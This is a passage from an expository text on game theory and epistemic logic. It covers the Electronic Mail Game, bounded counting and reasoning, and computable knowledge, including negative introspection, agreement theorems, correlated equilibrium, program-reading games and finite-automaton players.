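A counter that stops for good is one of several ways to break the induction. Dulleck calls it rough induction when a player skips some inductive steps. He considers permanent loss of count an extreme assumption, because people who lose track often recover the count, for instance at a round number. In his model, a temporary lapse by one player breaks the induction if it covers enough consecutive counts. His payoffs differ slightly from those above, in that a player who chooses A against B earns 1.

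With the payoffs used here, confusing two counts is enough to sustain play of B. Suppose that player 1 confuses 17 and 18 but counts exactly otherwise, and that both players choose B from 17 on. At "17 or 18", player 1 assigns probability 0.29 to the loss of her 17th message. This is below 1/3, the level at which B stops being worthwhile, and she expects about 0.13 from B. Player 2 at 17 is certain that player 1 plays B, because she does so at both 17 and 18.

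Dulleck also shows that the mere possibility of a lapse can affect play. If player 1 may lose track, and is more likely to the longer the exchange goes on, then beyond some number of messages both players choose B, even when both have counted exactly.

Coarse counting does not always help, however. Dulleck finds that Rubinstein's result returns if both players count in batches of three and each of player 1's batches overlaps equally with two of player 2's. Each cell then splits into an earlier and a later half of equal size, and the earlier half is always more probable, just as with exact counts. A merger can break the induction only if it is uneven, as in the top state of a stopped counter, where only one of the possible points is bad.

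Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, instead change the communication, so that players decide whether to send messages and lose some payoff by sending them. The game then has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore messages and another in which player 1 sends a single message in game b and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. Dulleck reports that players in their model also lose payoff by paying attention, and lose more the higher the largest number they can recognise. This is close to a payoff loss for each automaton state, and it supports an equilibrium in which the players choose B after enough messages.

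### Limits on reasoning instead of counting

Players who choose machines with stopped counters reason perfectly, but their machines count only up to a limit. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, studies the reverse case, in which players count perfectly but reason to a limited depth. He starts from Rubinstein's remark that people do not reason by mathematical induction.

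A level-0 player in this model does not reason and, in the main version, always plays B. Players at higher levels choose the best reply to what they expect of players at lower levels. A level-1 player therefore plays A at count 0 and B at every other count. A level-2 player 1 who has sent one message expects a level-0 player 2 to play B in any case, but a level-1 player 2 to play B only if the message arrived. With e = 0.1, she plays B if she thinks the probability that player 2 is at level 0 is above 11/30.

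Behavior at higher levels depends on these beliefs. If everyone expects an opponent exactly one level down, the required count rises with the level. A level-10 player 1 waits for a count of 6, and there is no count at which players of all levels choose B. But Strzalecki proves that if players keep giving enough weight to opponents well below them as levels rise, there is an equilibrium with a fixed count from which everyone plays B, however deeply they reason. The result still holds if the population includes perfect reasoners who know their own share of it, as long as that share is below one third.

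Limited reasoning alone does not produce the result, which also depends on what players believe about each other's limits. Similarly, with the stopped counters, the player who can count further gives up the extra counting only because the other player's machine stops.

### What the paradox shows

Lederman disputes the common textbook reading of the game as evidence that people need common knowledge to coordinate. He argues that the mathematics shows only that players will not play B if they have common knowledge of their own rationality and the rest of the set-up. Sensible people would play B after a few messages, so he concludes that some of the common-knowledge assumptions are false. He compares them to the assumption in physics that objects are points, which is useful in calculations but gives no reason to think that bridges have no length.

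He mainly suspects common knowledge of rationality, and he constructs an example without it. One type of player 1 plays B at count 1, although she loses 11/19 on average by doing so. A type of player 2 who gives probability 0.6 to facing her expects 7/19 from B at count 1, so it is rational for him to play it. Other types on both sides then rationally play B from count 2. When two of these meet, both are rational and each is certain that the other is, but they are not certain that they are both certain of it. Larger versions of the example allow any finite number of such levels of certainty.

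When the counters stop, the players who choose the machines can have common knowledge that both are rational and still coordinate, because their machines cannot act on the exact number of messages. Lederman mainly suspects the assumption of common knowledge of rationality, but he does not insist on this, and he mentions Binmore and Samuelson's work as a different kind of answer.

The case that troubles him most is generals who have exchanged seventeen messages and still do not attack. His explanation is the better one here. Generals can count to seventeen, so a shortage of states is unlikely to be the reason. The stopped counter better models a device with a small register, or someone who has stopped paying attention.

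Laboratory experiments are relevant to both explanations. Lederman cites several studies of close variants of the game in which many people choose the equivalent of B after a few messages. Strzalecki describes an experiment by Colin Camerer in which subjects played repeatedly with changing partners. In the early rounds few subjects played safe, and none did after six or more messages, as expected if their reasoning was limited. As they kept playing, subjects required more messages before taking the risk, until the number exceeded the maximum the experiment allowed.

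That maximum works much like a counter that stops, since neither player can see a higher number. Rubinstein, and later Binmore and Samuelson, had noted that a cap on messages creates equilibria in which players choose B at high counts. The subjects did not settle on one of these equilibria. They may have been learning to reason more deeply, or revising their opinion of how deeply others reasoned. Strzalecki adds that subjects have behaved differently in similar coordination games, so the upward drift may not be general.

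## Turing machines as players: knowledge the machine must compute

The automata in these games do no reasoning. A chooser with unlimited powers works out the best table, and an analyst works out what the machine knows in each state. A player who has to reason for herself is usually idealised as a Turing machine, which can compute anything that any program can, given unlimited time and storage.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994) defines an agent's knowledge by what the agent can compute, not by what a designer ascribes to it from outside. The agent knows a fact only if its own procedure, run on its local state, returns "yes" when queried about whether the agent knows that fact. So a machine that stores a large number knows the number's prime factors only if its procedure can find them.

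Binmore and Shin (1992), in *Algorithmic knowledge and game theory*, identify a player's knowledge with what she can infer using a Turing machine. Game theorists usually assume that rational players can reproduce each other's reasoning. They used to express this by saying that the players' perfect rationality is common knowledge, and Binmore and Shin ask what that could mean. One difficulty is that the formal definitions of common knowledge need a set of possible states before anyone can know anything. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, add that the definition presupposes that the model itself, including its states and partitions, is common knowledge among the players.

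### Why a machine cannot always know that it does not know

Shin and the philosopher Timothy Williamson modeled such players in 1994. They assumed that a state of the world is a complete description, including everything each individual knows and does not know, and that each individual has exactly the reasoning ability of some computing machine.

Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, summarise a model in which the machine starts with some facts and some mathematics, including arithmetic. It knows whatever follows from these, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. A program can list every sentence the machine knows, although the list never ends. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, reaches the same kind of list by imagining that we ask a machine to tell us everything it knows and don't interrupt.

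If a sentence is on the list, we will find it by waiting long enough, but if it is not, we may never learn that it is missing. Now suppose the machine always knew when it did not know something. For every sentence φ, either φ or "I do not know φ" would then appear on the list, so we could always find out whether the machine knows φ by waiting.

No machine that knows arithmetic, and knows only true things, can be like this. For any such machine, we can construct a sentence that it does not know without knowing that it does not know it:

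1. Write a program W that reads through the machine's list and stops if it finds the sentence "I do not know that W stops". W can refer to itself because a program can store a template of its own text and rebuild the whole from it.
2. Suppose W stops. Its run is then a finite calculation that anyone who knows arithmetic can check line by line, so the machine knows that W stops. But W stopped because it found "I do not know that W stops" on the list, and everything on the list is true. This is a contradiction.
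3. So W never stops, and the sentence it is looking for never appears.
4. The machine does not know that W stops, since this is false. It also does not know that it does not know, since that sentence is not on its list.

Of the five S5 properties, the machine lacks only the last, negative introspection. The other four make up a weaker system called S4. The argument assumes that the machine knows only truths, but in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* Lederman states a version for machines that can be wrong. If a program can list everything a machine is certain of, and the list includes the theorems of arithmetic, negative introspection would make the machine certain of a contradiction.

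The sentence about W is contrived, but the same difficulty arises when a player runs her opponent's program to see what it will do. The program may never give an answer, and there is no general method for finding out that it won't. In the model, the player also has unlimited time and is aware of every consequence of what she knows. People and real computers have neither advantage, so they will fall short of S5 long before they meet a sentence like the one about W.

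### A model without cells

Bacharach and Mongin note that the partition model, which Aumann used, corresponds exactly to S5, so it cannot describe a player who lacks negative introspection. A model of such a player instead assigns to each state the set of states that the player considers possible there, and these sets may overlap.

For example, suppose a player is a Turing machine that searches for a proof of φ. In state 1, φ is true and the search succeeds. In state 2, φ is false and the search runs forever. The player considers only state 1 possible in state 1, but both states possible in state 2. In state 2, a player whose information is described by the cells of a partition would reason that she would know φ if the state were 1, and that since she does not know φ, the state must be 2. The machine cannot reason this way, because its search never reaches a point at which it has failed.

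Common knowledge can still be defined by chains in such models, with each step going to a state that some player considers possible. But a chain can now run in only one direction, as it does here from state 2 to state 1.

### Which theorems survive

Aumann's agreement theorem does not need negative introspection if there are finitely many states. Lederman credits this result to Bacharach (1985) and Dov Samet (1990). It is enough that the players know only truths and know what they know, as Shin and Williamson's machines do.

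An example with three equally likely states shows why. In state 1, Bob considers states 1 and 2 possible. In state 2, he knows the state. In state 3, he considers states 2 and 3 possible. Suppose he gives some event the same probability q in every state. The event then has probability q within each of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2}. Adding the first two sets and subtracting the third, which is counted twice, gives all three states, so the event's overall probability is also q. If Alice's sets combine in a similar way and she always gives the event probability r, then its overall probability is also r, so q and r are equal.

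The theorem fails if players can fail to know what they know. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Alice considers states 1 and 2 possible when the state is 1 or 2, and states 2 and 3 possible when it is 3, while Bob always considers all three possible. In state 3, Alice knows that the state is not 1, but she cannot rule out state 2, where she would not know this. She gives the event "the state is 1 or 3" probability 1/2 in every state, and Bob gives it 2/3 in every state, so their disagreement is common knowledge.

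Lederman uses a five-state version of this example against a 1989 theorem of John Geanakoplos. Geanakoplos claimed that players who know only truths must agree if the sets they consider possible can be added and subtracted as Bob's can, a property he called balancedness. Alice's sets in the example are balanced, but only because of a set she considers possible in a state outside the three where the disagreement is common knowledge. Lederman's corrected condition, local balancedness, rules out using such a set. It also covers players with false beliefs and models with infinitely many states. The infinite case matters for Turing machines because there will normally be infinitely many complete descriptions of the world, and Samet showed in 1992 that knowing only truths and knowing what one knows do not guarantee agreement in such models.

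A related result about play fails even with three states. Aumann proved in 1987 that if players with the same prior probabilities have common knowledge of the game and of their rationality, their play forms a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by responding differently to her own information. Lederman's counterexample uses the following game, with Alice's payoff first.

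| | Bob plays l | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays u** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice plays d** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Alice always knows the state. She plays u in states 1 and 3 and d in state 2. This doesn't lower her payoff, because Bob always plays l. Bob has the same information as when he and Alice agreed. In states 1 and 3 he thinks u and d equally likely, so he expects 1.5 from l and 1 from r, and he plays l. In state 2 he is certain of d and plays l again. His payoff averages 1 over the three states, but it would average 4/3 if he ignored his information and always played r.

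The two results differ because subtracting one equation from another gives a valid equation, but subtracting one inequality from another may not give a valid inequality. In the agreement example, each of Bob's three sets gives the same probability, and that probability stays the same after we subtract the set we counted twice. Here, l is better than r on each of his three sets, but r is better on all three states together. Lederman's version of Aumann's 1987 result therefore requires the sets to combine by addition alone.

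### Knowing one's own program

We worked out that W never stops. If the machine could follow the same reasoning, it would conclude that it does not know that W stops. That sentence would then appear on its list and W would stop, so the machine must be missing something that we used. We used two facts about it, namely that everything it knows is true and which program lists its knowledge. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), also by Alexander, starts from Reinhardt's theorem that a machine of this kind cannot know both. It can know which program it is only if it does not know that it is always right.

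Reinhardt's theorem limits what it can mean for the players' programs to be common knowledge. If two machines have common knowledge of machine 1's program, then machine 1 knows its own program. If machine 1 also knows arithmetic and everything that follows from what it knows, it cannot know that all its knowledge is true. An outside analyst can know both the machine's program and that all the machine's knowledge is true.

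### Predicting an opponent who predicts back

*Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) examines what it takes to treat rational players as computing machines. Its first part imagines each player's type written on his forehead, which for a machine means that its opponent can read its program. The obvious way to play rationally is then to run the opponent's program and choose the best reply to what it does. But if both players do this, each waits for the other and neither ever moves. The rules of the game must therefore specify what happens to a player whose program never produces a move.

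In matching pennies, the winner can depend on how the game treats a program that never answers. Player 2 wins if the coins match, and each player submits a program that reads the other's program before showing its coin. Suppose that a program that never answers counts as showing heads. Player 2 can submit "run player 1's program on this program's own text, and show whatever it shows". If player 1's program answers, the coins match. If it never answers, neither does player 2's, so both count as heads and the coins still match. Player 2 wins against every program player 1 could submit, so no program of player 1's makes a best reply to every opponent. If player 1's program instead counted as showing tails when it never answered, he could win every time by running player 2's program and showing the opposite.

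The same construction works in any two-player game with finitely many moves. If a player's default move is a best reply to the other player's default move, she has a program that makes a best reply to every opponent. In other games such a program may not exist, and whether it does can depend on a rule unrelated to the players' preferences.

A program can sometimes do well without predicting anything. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit "cooperate if the opponent's program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". J. V. Howard published a program of this kind in 1988. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. Each program only has to compare two texts, but cooperation requires both players to have chosen exactly the same program.

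Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, examines more generally when prediction can work, assuming that the players' algorithms are common knowledge. Players can act rationally if the games belong to a natural class of solvable games and their opponents use rational algorithms, and the outcome is then an equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other classes of games and opponents, but each class needs its own algorithm, and none is rational on all of them. Either player can therefore predict the other only if their algorithms are already suited to each other.

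Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, proves that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in computable strategies, but that no algorithm can find one for every such game, so even an outsider cannot always work out what the players should do. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply.

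### When the opponent is a finite automaton

The result about negative introspection does not apply to finite automata. An automaton's state determines everything it knows, and for any finite list of questions a designer can build the right answers, "no" as well as "yes", into each state. Finite automata are exempt only because they cannot know arithmetic in Shin and Williamson's sense, and none can even check multiplications of numbers of every length.

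Best replies to finite automata are also easier to find. If a player knows her opponent's table, which has m states, she can draw an arrow from each state for each of her possible moves, leading to the opponent's next state. Her best long-run average payoff comes from the loop with the highest average among those she can reach. Against tit for tat, the average is 2 for steady cooperation, 1 for alternating and 0 for steady defection. Neither the best loop nor the shortest path into it needs to repeat a state, so a machine with at most m states can play the best reply. A Turing machine can always carry out this search, but Nachbar and Zame note that an automaton may be unable to, so even here the player may need to be a more powerful machine than the one she chooses.

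If the opponent's table is unknown, the player must first identify it. With two moves and a fixed starting state, there are 2^m ways to assign moves to the m states and m^(2m) ways to choose the transitions. This gives 64 tables for two states, 5,832 for three and more than a million for four. Many tables produce the same play. Among the 64 two-state tables, 40 repeat a single move forever and so amount to only two strategies, one for each move. The other 24 all behave differently, so the player has 26 strategies to distinguish.

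No amount of memory is enough to distinguish all 26 machines. The one-state machine that always cooperates and the two-state grim machine make the same moves until the player defects. Defecting reveals which one she faces, but if it is grim, she can never get cooperation back. Her best reply to the unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, for an average of 3, and her best reply to grim is never to defect, for an average of 2, so no strategy is a best reply to both. If these are the only two possibilities and she gives probability p to the unconditional cooperator, she should defect to test it only if 3p > 2, that is, if p > 2/3.

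Even when testing is harmless, a player needs memory to store the result. A machine that always identifies which of N strategies it faces needs at least N states, because it must finish in a different state for each. Machines with m states can follow at least 2^m strategies, since for any list of m moves there is a machine that repeats it forever. So if both players are limited to m states, neither can have a machine that identifies every possible opponent. If one player has enough states to do it, the other has far too few to do the same in return. Nachbar (1996) describes a different obstacle. Players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, choose best replies to those beliefs and revise them as they play may fail to learn to predict each other, because the demands of prediction and optimisation can conflict.

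A finite automaton also cannot recognise a copy of itself, at least if it reads the opponent's table one binary symbol at a time. Fully describing a table with m states, where m is at least 2, takes at least 3m symbols, one for each state's move and at least one for each of its two transitions. An automaton needs more than 3m states to recognise one particular string of that length, but it has only m. Howard's program can recognise its copy because a Turing machine has unlimited storage for reading and comparing the descriptions.

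What the machines learn by playing cannot justify the assumption that the machines are common knowledge. If the system contains only the run that the two chosen machines produce, both machines' tables are common knowledge at every point, even though neither machine stores anything about the other.

Now suppose each player can have any of the 64 tables, which gives 4,096 possible pairs, and each machine's local state includes its own table. In round 1, every starting state can occur with every other. Any machine that moves to its second state does so in response to some move by the opponent, and one possible opponent always makes that move and never leaves its starting state. The second state can therefore occur with a starting state, so the graph that determines common knowledge is connected. Throughout the game, the machines have common knowledge only of what is true of all the pairs, such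 as that neither machine has more than two states.

An equilibrium needs less than common knowledge, since each chooser only has to be right about the other's machine. The choosers may know more, for instance if someone tells them both which machines are in use. But a chooser who learns about the other machine by watching it play learns only about the states it enters. If she has seen only cooperation, she cannot tell whether the machine has a state for punishing her.
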